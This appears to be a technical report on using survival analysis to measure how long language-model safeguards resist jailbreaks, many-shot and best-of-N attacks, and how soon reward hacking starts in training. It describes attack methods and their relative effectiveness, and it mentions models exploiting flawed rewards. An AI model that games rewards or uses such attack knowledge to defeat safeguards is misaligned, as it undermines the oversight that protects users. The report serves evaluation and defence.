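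For each attempt, they add up the operations for the model's answer, the judge's verdict and the attack itself. In the search attack, this includes trying 128 candidate strings per attempt. Let R(λ) be the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded within λ attempts. Let C(λ) be the average number of operations per request up to that limit, where spending on a request stops at its first success. Plotting R against C for each limit gives a risk-compute curve, which is close to a survival curve turned upside down with computing as the clock. The main summary figure is the compute to 50% risk,

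C₅₀ = min { C(λ) : R(λ) ≥ 0.5 },

or the average spending at the smallest tested limit that breaks at least half of the requests.

When half the requests have broken, the attacker's average spending per request is lower than the spending at which a typical request breaks. Suppose each attempt costs one unit and breaks 16% of the remaining requests. Half have broken after four attempts, but the average spending is only 3.1 units, because the attacker spent less on the requests that broke early.

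The table gives the compute to 50% risk in trillions of operations. "Not reached" means the attack broke fewer than half of the requests within ten attempts.

| Model | Search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
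| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Tulu 3's developers published the model after each stage of its training, so readers can see when its resistance to attack changed. Supervised fine-tuning made the base model much harder to break. Preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, then undid part of the gain, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards undid more. Under the template attack, the final model took half as much effort to break as the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the success rate within ten attempts rose from 50% to 90%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few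 attacks and that rewarding correct answers can displace careful refusals, but they did not test this. Whatever the cause, a developer who measures a delay midway through training has to measure it again at the end.

Qwen3 4B has a version with extra safety training by reinforcement learning. Against this version, the rewriting attack needed 43% more resources and the template attack 16% more. But the search attack succeeded on 67% of requests, up from 36% on the ordinary model. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is probably because the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, whereas the search attack produces strings that nobody would write. Against the rewriting attack, the safety-trained model did worse than the ordinary one at small budgets and better at larger ones.

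The average also hides large differences between kinds of request. For the safety-trained model under the template attack, harassment requests take about five times as much effort to break as cybercrime requests. The extra resistance to harassment requests does not delay someone who wants help with a cyberattack.

The main patterns held on a second set of 100 requests, although the two sets overlap. The study allowed only ten attempts, used small models, and tested no attacks that adapted to a particular defence. The judge also made mistakes. In one example, the rewriting attack turned a request about downloading pirated files into one about sharing open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success.

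The compute used for judging also affects the figures. By the formula above, a 300-token answer from the smallest Qwen2.5 model takes about 0.3 trillion operations, so ten answers take about 3 trillion. The table shows 8.2 trillion for the template attack, so most of this must come from the judge, which an attacker who reads the answers wouldn't need. The attacker's own compute therefore probably rose with model size by considerably more than the 2.8-fold increase in the table. It was still small, since even the search attack, the slowest of the three, took only about one to three minutes per request on one graphics card.

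### The quickest attack sets the time

An attacker who can choose among several attacks will use the one that works soonest. If attack i would take time Tᵢ, the model's time to failure is

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ).

Suppose one attack takes 10 hours and another takes 12. A safety measure that lengthens the first to 1,000 hours makes that attack 100 times slower, but it delays the attacker by only two hours, because they can switch to the second.

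In the results of Ehghaghi and colleagues, the template attack took the least effort against every model in the table, so its column measures the delay. Safety training therefore added 16% to the effort needed to break Qwen3 4B, but a developer who tested only the rewriting attack would have reported 43%. The loss of protection against the search attack did not change this minimum, but it would matter if the developer later blocked the other two attacks.

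He and colleagues found a more extreme case with an open-weight model from OpenAI. One attack failed on all 200 requests after 100 attempts at each. Another succeeded on 97% of the same requests, with an average of about seven attempts per request, counting 100 for each request it failed on. A tester who used only the first attack would have had 200 censored trials and no sign of a problem.

The tester should take the minimum time across attacks separately for each request, because averages can hide how well attacks complement each other. If two attacks each take 1 hour on half of the requests and 19 hours on the other half, both average 10 hours. But if each is quick on the requests where the other is slow, an attacker who alternates between them breaks every request with at most two hours of work. Someone who doesn't know which of k attacks will work can take turns among them and spend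 at most k times the minimum, so having to guess gives little protection when there are only a few attacks.

Which attack succeeds soonest also depends on the unit of time. The attack that needs the fewest attempts may need the most computing on the attacker's own machines, so a provider that relies on bans may have to worry about a different attack than one that relies on making attacks expensive.

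The same rule applies to flaws in a reward. Lyu and colleagues could usually predict which fake answer a model would exploit first from how many rewards per step that answer earned at the start of training. The step at which exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to that number. In four more runs, they blocked one kind of fake answer, and each time the model exploited another. If a developer blocks a fake answer that earns six rewards per step and the next one earns three, exploitation starts about twice as late, however thoroughly the developer blocked the first.

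Testers cannot try every attack, and an untried attack may be quicker. For the model as a whole, the shortest time in the test is therefore only an upper limit on how long a capable attacker would take.

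## Estimating time to failure when many trials never fail

When a safeguard works well, most trials are censored, meaning that they end before any failure. Averaging only the recorded failures leaves out the trials in which the safeguard did best. Counting each censored trial as a failure at the moment it stopped is also wrong, because each would have lasted longer. Survival analysis counts a trial that ended after 20 attempts without a failure as having survived those 20 attempts, without assigning it a failure time.

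### The Kaplan–Meier estimate by hand

A tester attacks eight harmful requests and counts the attempts on each. One request breaks at attempt 3, two at attempt 8 and one at attempt 15. Two others are still unbroken at the limit of 20 attempts. The last two trials end early because the test server crashes, one after 5 attempts and the other after 10.

The standard method for such data, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works out the hazard at each attempt where something failed. If n trials were still running just before that attempt and d of them failed at it, the estimated hazard is d/n, and a share 1 − d/n got through. Multiplying these shares gives the survival curve:

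Ŝ(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …, for all failure times up to t.

| Attempt | Trials still running | Failures | Estimated hazard | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1/8 | 87.5% |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 2/6 | 87.5% × 4/6 = 58.3% |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 58.3% × 2/3 = 38.9% |

The trial that crashed after attempt 5 is one of the eight counted at attempt 3 but is no longer counted at attempt 8, so the estimate uses only the attempts the tester observed. Cruder methods give worse estimates. Counting four failures in eight trials gives an estimate of 50% survival at attempt 20, which assumes that both interrupted trials would have lasted that long. Discarding the two interrupted trials gives 33%, because it ignores the attempts they survived.

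With eight trials, these figures are all imprecise. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to estimate the error of a Kaplan–Meier curve, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0% to 78% around the final estimate of 39%.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that an interrupted trial was as likely to fail later as the trials that continued. This holds when a server crash interrupts the trial. If a tester abandons the requests that look too hard to break, the remaining ones are easier to break and the estimated curve falls too fast. If every trial has the same budget and runs until it fails or the budget runs out, this problem does not arise, and the curve is the share of trials that have not yet failed.

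Bans need more care, because if the tester treats banned trials as censored, the curve shows how long the model would resist attackers who are never banned. In the earlier example, with a 0.1% chance of success and a 2% chance of a ban at each attempt, that curve has 9.5% of attackers succeeding within 100 attempts. Only 4.2% actually succeed, because most are banned first. The 9.5% figure is useful for comparing two models, and the 4.2% figure is useful to a provider who wants to know how many attacks will succeed.

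### Medians, early percentiles and limited means

The median time to failure is the point where the survival curve first reaches 50% or less, which in the example is attempt 15. The median of the four recorded failures alone is only 8. If the curve never falls to 50%, the test gives only a lower limit on the median. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) is a good example of how to report this. It estimates the conversation turn at which an agent's compliance with an instruction falls to 50%. If compliance is still above 50% at turn 25, the last one tested, it reports "> 25".

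Early percentiles are often more useful for safety than the median. The 10th percentile is the time by which a tenth of the trials have failed, here attempt 3. A short test can reach it even when the median is far out of range, and it describes the failures that a provider has to deal with first. Estimating it takes a good number of trials, because with only eight, a single failure drops the survival curve below 90%.

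An ordinary mean is out of reach whenever some trials never fail, because it depends on how long those trials would have lasted. The tester can instead calculate the mean time up to a fixed horizon, counting any trial that gets that far as having lasted exactly that long. This equals the area under the survival curve up to the horizon. For 20 attempts, the example gives

3 × 1 + 5 × 0.875 + 7 × 0.583 + 5 × 0.389 ≈ 13.4 attempts.

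The choice of horizon can change which measure looks better. The start of this report described two invented measures, one that stretched the curve fourfold and one that removed the flaw for 47% of requests. The first has the higher mean with a horizon of 400 attempts (289 attempts against 260), but the lower mean with a horizon of 1,600 (541 against 829). A tester should therefore set the horizon beforehand, preferably at the point when exposure is due to end.

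### Requests that differ in difficulty

Averages mislead even when every trial runs until it fails. Suppose half of the requests break with a chance of 0.1 per attempt and the other half with a chance of 0.001. The easy half takes 10 attempts on average and the hard half 1,000, so the overall mean is 505. But the share still unbroken after t attempts is

S(t) = 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ + 0.5 × 0.999ᵗ,

which reaches 50% at attempt 33 and 90% at attempt 3. Someone who hears "505 attempts on average" would not expect a tenth of the requests to break within three.

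A constant hazard does not fit such a pool, whether the tester estimates it from the first attempt, when 5.05% of requests break, or from the mean number of attempts needed to break a request, which gives 1 in 505.

| Attempts | True share unbroken | Constant hazard from the first attempt | Constant hazard from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 60% | 98% |
| 33 | 50% | 18% | 94% |
| 100 | 45% | 0.6% | 82% |
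| 1,000 | 18% | about 0% | 14% |

The hazard of the whole pool falls from 5% at the first attempt to 0.1% after 100 because the easy requests have already been broken. No request has become harder to break, so a falling hazard doesn't show that a model grows more resistant as an attack continues.

Real pools contain many levels of difficulty, so the share broken can keep rising slowly for a very long time. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the success rate of repeated sampling grows slowly, as a power of the number of samples, but grows exponentially when the attacker also injects adversarial text into the prompt. A developer who extrapolates from one kind of attack to the other could be wrong by a wide margin.

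A limit on attempts also works much better for requests that the model already resists than for easy ones. If the provider cuts each user off after ten attempts, 65% of the easy requests will already have broken, compared with 1% of the hard ones. A tester who can sort requests by topic or difficulty should estimate a curve for each group before estimating one for all requests together.

### Medians that leave out the survivors

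In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) applied these methods to three small open models. There were 60 harmful prompts, 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Each model received each prompt repeatedly, with the same wording, until another model judged an answer harmful or ten tries had passed.

The published table gives Llama 3.2 a median time to jailbreak of 2 tries, although 90% of the prompts never broke it. Phi-3 Mini also gets a median of 2, although 57% of its prompts still hadn't succeeded after five tries. Neither figure can be the median of all 60 prompts, so we can infer that they cover only the prompts that succeeded, although a note under the table suggests that rows with more than half of the prompts censored should have no median. The table's other figures are enough to work out what the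 summaries over all prompts should have been.

| Model | Prompts that broke it | Printed median | Median over all prompts | 10th percentile over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 of 60 | 2 | above 10 | 7 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 of 60 | 2 | between 6 and 10 | 1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 of 60 | 6 | above 10 | above 10 |

Phi-3 broke on five times as many prompts as Llama, and a tenth of the prompts had broken it by the first try, yet the printed medians make the two models look equally weak. Llama's median of 7 for misinformation rests on a single prompt, the only one of 20 that ever succeeded. Topol compares it with a median of 1 for Phi-3, where 16 of the 20 succeeded.

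The survival curves themselves do not have this problem, and they clearly separate Phi-3 from the other two. The judge limits their precision because it disagreed with human labels on 17% of a separate set of cases.

Topol also finds that the hazard of Phi-3 falls over the ten tries, and describes the early tries as a window in which the model's safeguards weaken. If each try is a fresh start with the same prompt, a mixture of easy and hard prompts would produce the same pattern even if the safeguards never weakened. Topol suggests closer monitoring or resetting the conversation during this window, but a reset cannot help if the tries were already independent.

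### Comparing two curves

Testers often use the log-rank test to find out whether two models really differ. For each attempt at which a request failed, the test calculates how many failures each model should have had if both had the same hazard. If 6 requests are still unbroken on the old model and 12 on the new one, and 3 requests break at the next attempt, equal hazards predict 1 failure on the old model and 2 on the new. The test adds up the differences between actual and predicted failures for one model, squares the total and divides it by its variance. If the hazards are equal, the result will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

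For Topol's models, the test gives 24.9 for Phi-3 against Llama and 31.2 for Phi-3 against Qwen, so there is little doubt that Phi-3 was easier to break. Llama against Qwen gives 0.49, which is no evidence of a difference. In the general harm category, however, the same pair gives 4.34, and Topol concludes that Qwen is more resilient there. Twenty prompts per category are too few to settle this. Llama was broken on 4 of the 20 and Qwen on none, and an exact test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.11. The comparison is also one of nine by category, so a chance result among them would not be surprising.

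The log-rank test is also poor at detecting differences between curves that cross, because an early advantage for one measure cancels a later advantage for the other. The stretched curve and the levelling curve in the earlier example cross at 400 attempts. A tester who expects curves to cross would do better to compare them at chosen times, or to compare the mean time to failure up to a chosen horizon.

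The hazard ratio, which is the hazard in one group divided by the hazard in another, is the usual measure of the size of a difference. A p-value doesn't measure this. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, use the hazard ratio to test whether AI agents are easier to misuse in some languages than in others. Their automated attacker tries to get an agent to carry out a harmful task through a series of requests. It can try up to ten plans per task, with up to ten conversation turns per plan, and time is measured in plans. The 176 prompts come from 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways.

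In English, between 83% and 87% of the prompts succeeded against the agent built on Qwen3-Next within ten plans, depending on whether the prompt named the tools to use. Only 26% to 32% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its median time to failure is more than ten plans. To compare all the agents on one scale, Talokar and colleagues add up the share of prompts that had succeeded by each plan, from the first to the tenth. A prompt that succeeds on the third plan is counted eight times (for plans 3 to 10), and one that never succeeds adds nothing. This reverses the limited mean, so a higher total means earlier failure. The agents' ranking stayed the same at different numbers of plans. The intervals around the curves are probably too narrow, because Greenwood's formula treats four wordings of one task as four independent trials.

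For the languages, they fit a Cox model, in which a risk factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every point on the clock:

h(s | x) = h₀(s) × exp(βx).

Here s is the plan number, x indicates the language, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio relative to English. Each harmful task has its own baseline hazard h₀, so the model compares languages within a task, and differences in difficulty between tasks don't distort the comparison. This also avoids much of the problem with mixed pools.

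Of the 18 hazard ratios, 13 had 95% intervals that included 1, meaning no clear difference from English. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu, and GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. The largest effect was for Qwen3-Next in Telugu, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.74. At a ratio of 0.57, near the middle of that interval, a task with a 20% chance of surviving all ten plans in English would have about a 40% chance in Telugu.

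From the conversation records, Talokar and colleagues think the hazard was low mainly because Qwen3-Next used the tools imperfectly in these languages, so its output did not achieve the harmful goal. The result does not mean that the safeguards work better in Telugu. A hazard can be low because the model is incompetent, and that kind of delay will shrink as the model improves.

### When the hazard ratio changes over time

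A single hazard ratio is a fair summary only if the ratio stays roughly constant over time. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, found that it did not in a study of 36,951 conversation turns with nine models. Each model first answered a factual question correctly, and a simulated user then challenged the answer up to eight times, for instance by claiming expertise or appealing to what most people think. They counted the model's first inconsistent answer as the failure, so the failures were wrong answers, not harmful ones. They treated conversations that stayed correct through all eight challenges as censored.

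Abrupt changes of content from one prompt to the next were associated with a much higher hazard, about 4.7 times as high for GPT-4o. But the effect varied over the conversation, so 4.7 is an average over turns and may not describe any particular turn well.

An alternative is the accelerated failure time model, which describes a measure's effect as multiplying the time to failure by a constant. The measure that turned S₀(t) into S₀(t/4) at the start of the report has an acceleration factor of 4. This is a natural way to describe a delay, since "four times as many attempts" means the same at every point on the curve. An acceleration factor of 4 is equivalent to a hazard ratio of one quarter when the hazard is constant, but otherwise the two generally differ.

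Li and colleagues tested both kinds of model on conversations held back from the fitting. Both ranked the conversations well by how soon they would fail, but the accelerated models predicted the probability of survival more accurately. The average squared error of their predictions was about 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the Cox models. Always predicting a 50% chance of survival would score 0.25, so the Cox models' probabilities were worse than a constant guess. To judge whether a delay will outlast a response time, a developer needs accurate probabilities, which a ranking doesn't provide.

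Li and colleagues found that conversations whose prompts had drifted further in total seemed to be safer, and they suggest that models adapt as a conversation goes on. This finding deserves more suspicion, because a conversation that fails at the second turn has had little time to drift. Unless the totals cover the same number of turns in every conversation, a high total may result from lasting longer rather than cause it. Li and colleagues also report that the quarter of conversations with the most total drift failed earliest, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

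The fitted model can also act as an alarm by estimating, at each turn, the chance of failure within the next two turns. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the 88 test conversations that ended in failure, with a median warning of two turns. It also raised an alert in 19% of the 52 that did not fail. Li and colleagues ran this on finished conversations, so whether anyone could have used the warning in time remains untested. For harmful failures, two turns would be enough for an automatic block but not for a person who has to read the conversation first.

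### When no trial fails

When every trial is censored, as sometimes happens, the Kaplan–Meier curve stays at 100%, which makes the safeguard look perfect however short the test was. The tester can still put a lower limit on the mean time to failure by making one assumption.

Let T be the total exposure, added up over all trials, and suppose the hazard is constant with a mean time to failure of M. The chance of seeing no failure at all is then e^(−T/M). This equals 5% when T/M is the natural logarithm of 20, which is very nearly 3. If M were below T/3, a test without failures would be less than 5% likely, so the 95% lower limit is

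M ≥ T/3.

A single failure lowers the limit to T/4.7. The rule can also be used to work out how long a test must run. In the earlier example, a provider who needed 24 hours to respond and accepted a 5% risk needed a mean delay of about 470 hours. Supporting that figure takes around 1,400 hours of attack without a success.

None of the 20 general harm prompts broke Qwen in Topol's test. Each was tried ten times, for a total of 200 attempts, so the lower limit on the mean number of attempts needed for a success is 67, and the chance of success per attempt could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 78% of the time. Topol describes this category as "completely resistant", but 200 attempts are far too few to support that.

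The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of a constant hazard, which treats many short trials as equivalent to one long trial. In the earlier example, breaking the model takes seven hours of work that cannot be split among people. Suppose 100 testers each spend two hours on it and none succeeds. The total exposure is 200 hours, so the rule gives a lower limit of 67 hours, but every tester would have succeeded after seven. For attacks that require learning or preparation, the length of the longest trials matters more than the total exposure.

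A weaker statement does not depend on a constant hazard. If none of 20 randomly chosen prompts broke the model within ten tries, then with 95% confidence no more than 14% of such prompts would do so. This applies only up to ten tries, and only to the attack that the tester used. The attack discussed earlier failed on all 200 requests after 100 attempts at each. Under the constant-hazard rule, those 20,000 attempts imply a mean of at least 6,700 attempts before success, but a different attack on the same model needed about seven.

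### Lower bounds for prompts that nobody has tested

The estimates so far describe a set of tested prompts, but a provider may also want to know how long the model is likely to stay safe on a new prompt, in order to set a usage limit or add checks. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for this. It measures time to failure as the number of answers a model generates to one prompt until an automatic classifier flags one as unsafe. For each new prompt, the method predicts a number that the true time to failure should equal or exceed in, say, 90% of cases.

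The method first trains a statistical model to predict the time to failure, including its early percentiles, from the text of the prompt. These predictions may be badly off, so the tester corrects them with a second set of prompts. The tester takes an early percentile as a lower bound on the time to failure and checks on what share of these prompts the tested model failed sooner. If the share is more than 10%, the bounds are too high, and the tester moves to a lower percentile until the share is 10% or less.

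Checking a bound of 400 can take 400 answers, so Davidov and colleagues test only a random selection of prompts, each all the way up to its bound. Stopping at 250 would use most of those answers without showing whether the bound holds. They weight each tested prompt by the inverse of its chance of selection to make up for similar prompts left out, so a prompt with a one in four chance counts four times.

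The tester sets these chances. Let πᵢ be the chance of testing prompt i, bᵢ its predicted bound and B the total budget. Prompts with a very small chance get a very large weight, which makes the result erratic. The method therefore minimises the average of 1/πᵢ while keeping the expected amount of testing, the sum of πᵢbᵢ, within B. The solution makes πᵢ proportional to 1/√bᵢ, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, a prompt whose bound is four times as high as another's is half as likely to be tested.

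Suppose there are 1,000 prompts to check, half with a bound of 100 and half with a bound of 400, and a budget of 75,000 answers. The best chances are then one half for the lower bound and one quarter for the higher, so the tester expects to test 250 and 125 prompts. If 20 of the 250 fail before their bound and 15 of the 125 do, the estimated failure share is

(20 × 2 + 15 × 4) / 1,000 = 10%,

and the bounds just pass.

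Davidov and colleagues tried the method on nearly 100,000 sentence openings, which a small Llama model had to complete without toxic language, and generated about 30 million answers. Their bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget they tried, and rose as the budget grew, which made them more informative. A simpler scheme that did not use the prompt to set the budget gave invalid bounds at small budgets.

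The 90% is an average over prompts like those in the test. The bounds could hold for all ordinary prompts and fail for all of the most dangerous ones, provided the dangerous ones make up no more than a tenth of the total. Davidov and colleagues warn against picking out the prompts with especially high or low bounds and expecting the guarantee to apply to them. An attacker also selects prompts, searching for ones on which the model fails early, so the bounds are better suited to accidental harm in ordinary use than to deliberate attacks.

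The guarantee also requires the tester to set each prompt's budget without looking at the answers. Stopping early because the answers look safe would bring back the problem of abandoned trials. Two of the same researchers, Feldman and Romano, have since studied budgets that change during a test of multi-turn attacks, in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026). Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) build on both papers in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, which covers tasks that arrive one after another. They predict how many steps an agent needs to succeed, so they give an upper bound, but they note that the approach could also estimate the time to unsafe behaviour.

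In the setting Lotan and colleagues study, each result changes the bound and the budget for the next task. The statistics remain valid because a random draw with a known probability decides whether to run a task up to its bound, so the tasks that ran can stand in for those that did not. Without this correction, counting every unfinished run as one that exceeded its bound makes the bounds needlessly wide, and ignoring unfinished runs makes the bounds fail more often than they should. In tests on software repair and document retrieval, a standard correction kept the bounds valid but too wide, while Lotan and colleagues' method came closer to the 90% target with tighter bounds. None of these methods corrects for a judge that misses unsafe answers.

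## Testing whether a failure was prevented or only postponed

A lower limit on the time to failure doesn't show whether the failure would ever have happened. To find out, a tester can run the test longer, measure how failure grows with pressure, or fit a model in which some cases never fail. These methods are better at detecting a delay than at proving prevention.

### Running the test for longer

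Suppose reward hacking starts at step 150 without a safety measure, and a run with the measure shows no hacking by the time training ends at step 400. The measure may have prevented the hacking, or it may have postponed it to, say, step 500. If it only postponed the hacking, it did so by a factor of at least 2.7 (400 divided by 150). Continuing to step 800 without hacking would raise that minimum to 5.3, and ruling out a tenfold delay would take 1,500 steps. If unprotected runs took 350 steps to fail, a 400-step run without hacking would be almost no evidence that the measure works. A tester should therefore report the length of the test as a multiple of the unprotected time to failure.

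*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that hacking rates stayed nearly unchanged when a set of training runs was extended from 400 steps to 800. A result like this is evidence against a sharp rise in failures just after the original end, and its strength depends on the number of runs. If a tester extends ten clean runs and all ten stay clean, up to 26% of such runs could still fail in the added period, at 95% confidence.

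Extending a training run is a useful test only if the training pressure continues. Developers often shrink the weight changes to almost nothing towards the planned end of training, so a run can look settled because the model has nearly stopped learning. The tester has to keep the changes large enough for the model to keep learning during the extra time. The quality of a model's work can also rise for a long time before it falls, so a run that ends during the rise looks better than it is.

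The same problem affects repeated jailbreak attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a count of attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, which requires some randomness in the prompt, the model or the defence. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeated unchanged requests 500 times with the model's randomness turned off, and the success rate barely rose. A nearly flat success rate under those conditions doesn't show how the model would respond to 500 different attempts.

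Hughes and colleagues also found a plateau caused by their grading. Their main attack submitted up to 10,000 random variations of each request and stopped once a classifier flagged an answer as harmful. People then reviewed the flagged answers and overruled some of them. Those requests were counted as unbroken even though the attack on them had ended early. As a result, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appeared to reach a limit that the test had not established. The tester should have continued the attack or treated these trials as censored at the point where the attack stopped.

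Longer tests can also make prevention look like delay, because the judge's false alarms add up over more attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests produced an apparent attack success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal manual review. Some of the successes added by repetition were probably real, but a tester has to confirm the late failures before concluding that the safeguard only delayed them.

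### Many-shot jailbreaking

Even a short test can show that a safety measure only postpones failure if the tester varies the pressure on the model and measures how quickly it fails. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) describes an attack that fills a single prompt with examples of the unwanted behaviour, so the delay is measured by the number of examples. On some tasks, the attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256.

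For each number of examples n, they measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a harmful answer. A loss of 0 means the answer is certain, and a loss of 1 means a probability of 37%. On average, the loss followed a power law:

loss = C × n^(−a) + K.

C sets the starting level, the exponent a sets how fast the loss falls as the attacker adds examples, and K is the floor that the loss approaches.

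Suppose K is zero and the attack starts to work when the loss falls to some value L. Setting C × n^(−a) equal to L gives

n = (C / L)^(1/a).

Doubling C therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/a), which is 4 if a is 0.5 and 16 if a is 0.25. The same improvement in the starting level delays failure much longer when the attack gains strength slowly.

Anil and colleagues reported that ordinary safety training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, raised C and left the exponent about the same. Training the model on the attack itself, with up to ten examples per prompt, had the same effect. They concluded that such changes "only temporarily delay" the point at which jailbreaks start working. A test with no examples in the prompt would have shown a clear improvement, but not that the failure was only delayed.

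They thought a lasting solution would have to reduce the exponent or raise the floor, but reducing the exponent can still leave failure only postponed. If C = 8, a = 0.5 and an attack works at a loss of 1, the attacker needs 64 examples. Doubling C raises this to 256 and halving the exponent raises it to 4,096, but the model still fails in both cases. Only an exponent of zero or a floor above 1 keeps the loss from ever reaching 1.

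Even a floor may only postpone failure if an attacker can resubmit the prompt. If K is 7, the chance of the harmful answer stays below about 0.09% however many examples the prompt contains, but an attacker who keeps trying would still succeed after about 1,100 attempts on average. The number could be lower, because the loss covers only particular harmful answers and others might be just as useful to the attacker.

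A model's context window, the length of text it can read at once, limits the number of examples in the attack and so can stop it from working. But Anil and colleagues noted that the longest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023, a factor of 2,500. To keep pace with that growth, C would have to rise 50-fold if a is 0.5, or 7-fold if a is 0.25. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also had larger exponents, so a given rise in C delayed the attack less on them. Combining the attack with another jailbreak could lower C again and undo part of the delay.

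Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) later found, in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, that training can change the exponent. They fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion weights on about 4,000 examples, some of them attacks followed by proper refusals and the rest ordinary conversations. The loss then fell much more slowly as the number of examples in the prompt grew, and in several cases it stopped falling. With 48 examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model almost never complied with the attack, while the original was highly vulnerable.

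This is better evidence of prevention than a higher starting level, but it comes from a narrow range of attack lengths. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the dataset, and tested with up to 48. Anil and colleagues had earlier trained on up to ten and tested on up to 30. A claim of prevention needs evidence that the resistance extends to attacks longer than those in training, which Ackerman and Panickssery's result doesn't provide.

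On one set of harmful questions the loss kept falling, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 examples, about four times as much text as fit in the model's context window. Their margin of error for the slope puts the number anywhere from about 200 to 2,200. If so, the limited context window provided part of the protection, and a version of the model with a longer window would need a new test.

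### Repeated sampling

Repeated jailbreak attempts also follow something close to a power law. Hughes and colleagues fitted

−log(success rate) = A × N^(−b),

where N is the number of random variations tried per request. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests after 100 variations and 78% after 10,000. Those two points imply an exponent b of about 0.28, so doubling A would multiply the number of attempts needed by about 12. The exponent was similar for many of the models, while A varied a good deal. By this measure, the better-defended models mostly delayed the attack for longer.

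Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate of text attacks after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. They suggested that the attack might eventually succeed on any request, but wanted evidence from many more attempts. A power law without a floor implies this, but a good fit up to 10,000 attempts can't rule out a floor that appears only after more attempts.

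The exponent depends on the requests as well as the model. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models each request as having its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and shows that the exponent then depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. If many do, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls slowly. A developer who tests a safety measure on a different set of requests could therefore mistake a change in the requests for a change in the model.

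Halder and colleagues explain the slow and fast growth described earlier by looking at the safest prompts. Let P be the chance that a single answer to a given prompt is safe. The share of prompts that have produced no unsafe answer after k answers is the average of Pᵏ over all prompts. In the long run, this share depends on how close P comes to 1 for the safest prompts.

- If some prompts have a P of exactly 1, the curve levels off at their share, and the model has prevented those failures.
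- If P comes as close to 1 as one likes but never reaches it, the share unbroken falls as a power of k, roughly k^(−ν), where ν is smaller when more prompts are nearly safe.
- If every prompt has at least some minimum chance of failure, the share falls exponentially.

The share of prompts still unbroken falls much faster under an exponential than under a power law. With ν = 0.3, the power law halves that share between 100 and 1,000 answers. If every prompt also has at least a 1% chance of failure per answer, the share falls by a further factor of about 8,500. Halder and colleagues found the exponential pattern when they added adversarial text to the prompts of a small Llama model, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law under attack. An exponential fall is good evidence that the safeguard only postponed failure on the tested prompts. A power law is harder to interpret, since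 every prompt may still fail eventually.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both patterns. The study's main attack adds random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. On one small Qwen model, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred, with no sign of settling. Biroli thinks the later exponential fall may come from the size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest prompt, and once the attack has broken nearly all the others, the curve falls at that prompt's constant rate. With more prompts, the exponential part would begin later.

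Biroli's model uses five numbers to describe how the difficulty of prompts and the effect of the noise vary. When fitted to the first 100 attempts, it predicted the share of prompts still unbroken at up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2 on two language models. The method of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2. Biroli tested only open language models with 3 to 9 billion weights, so the dispute over the shape isn't settled for larger ones.

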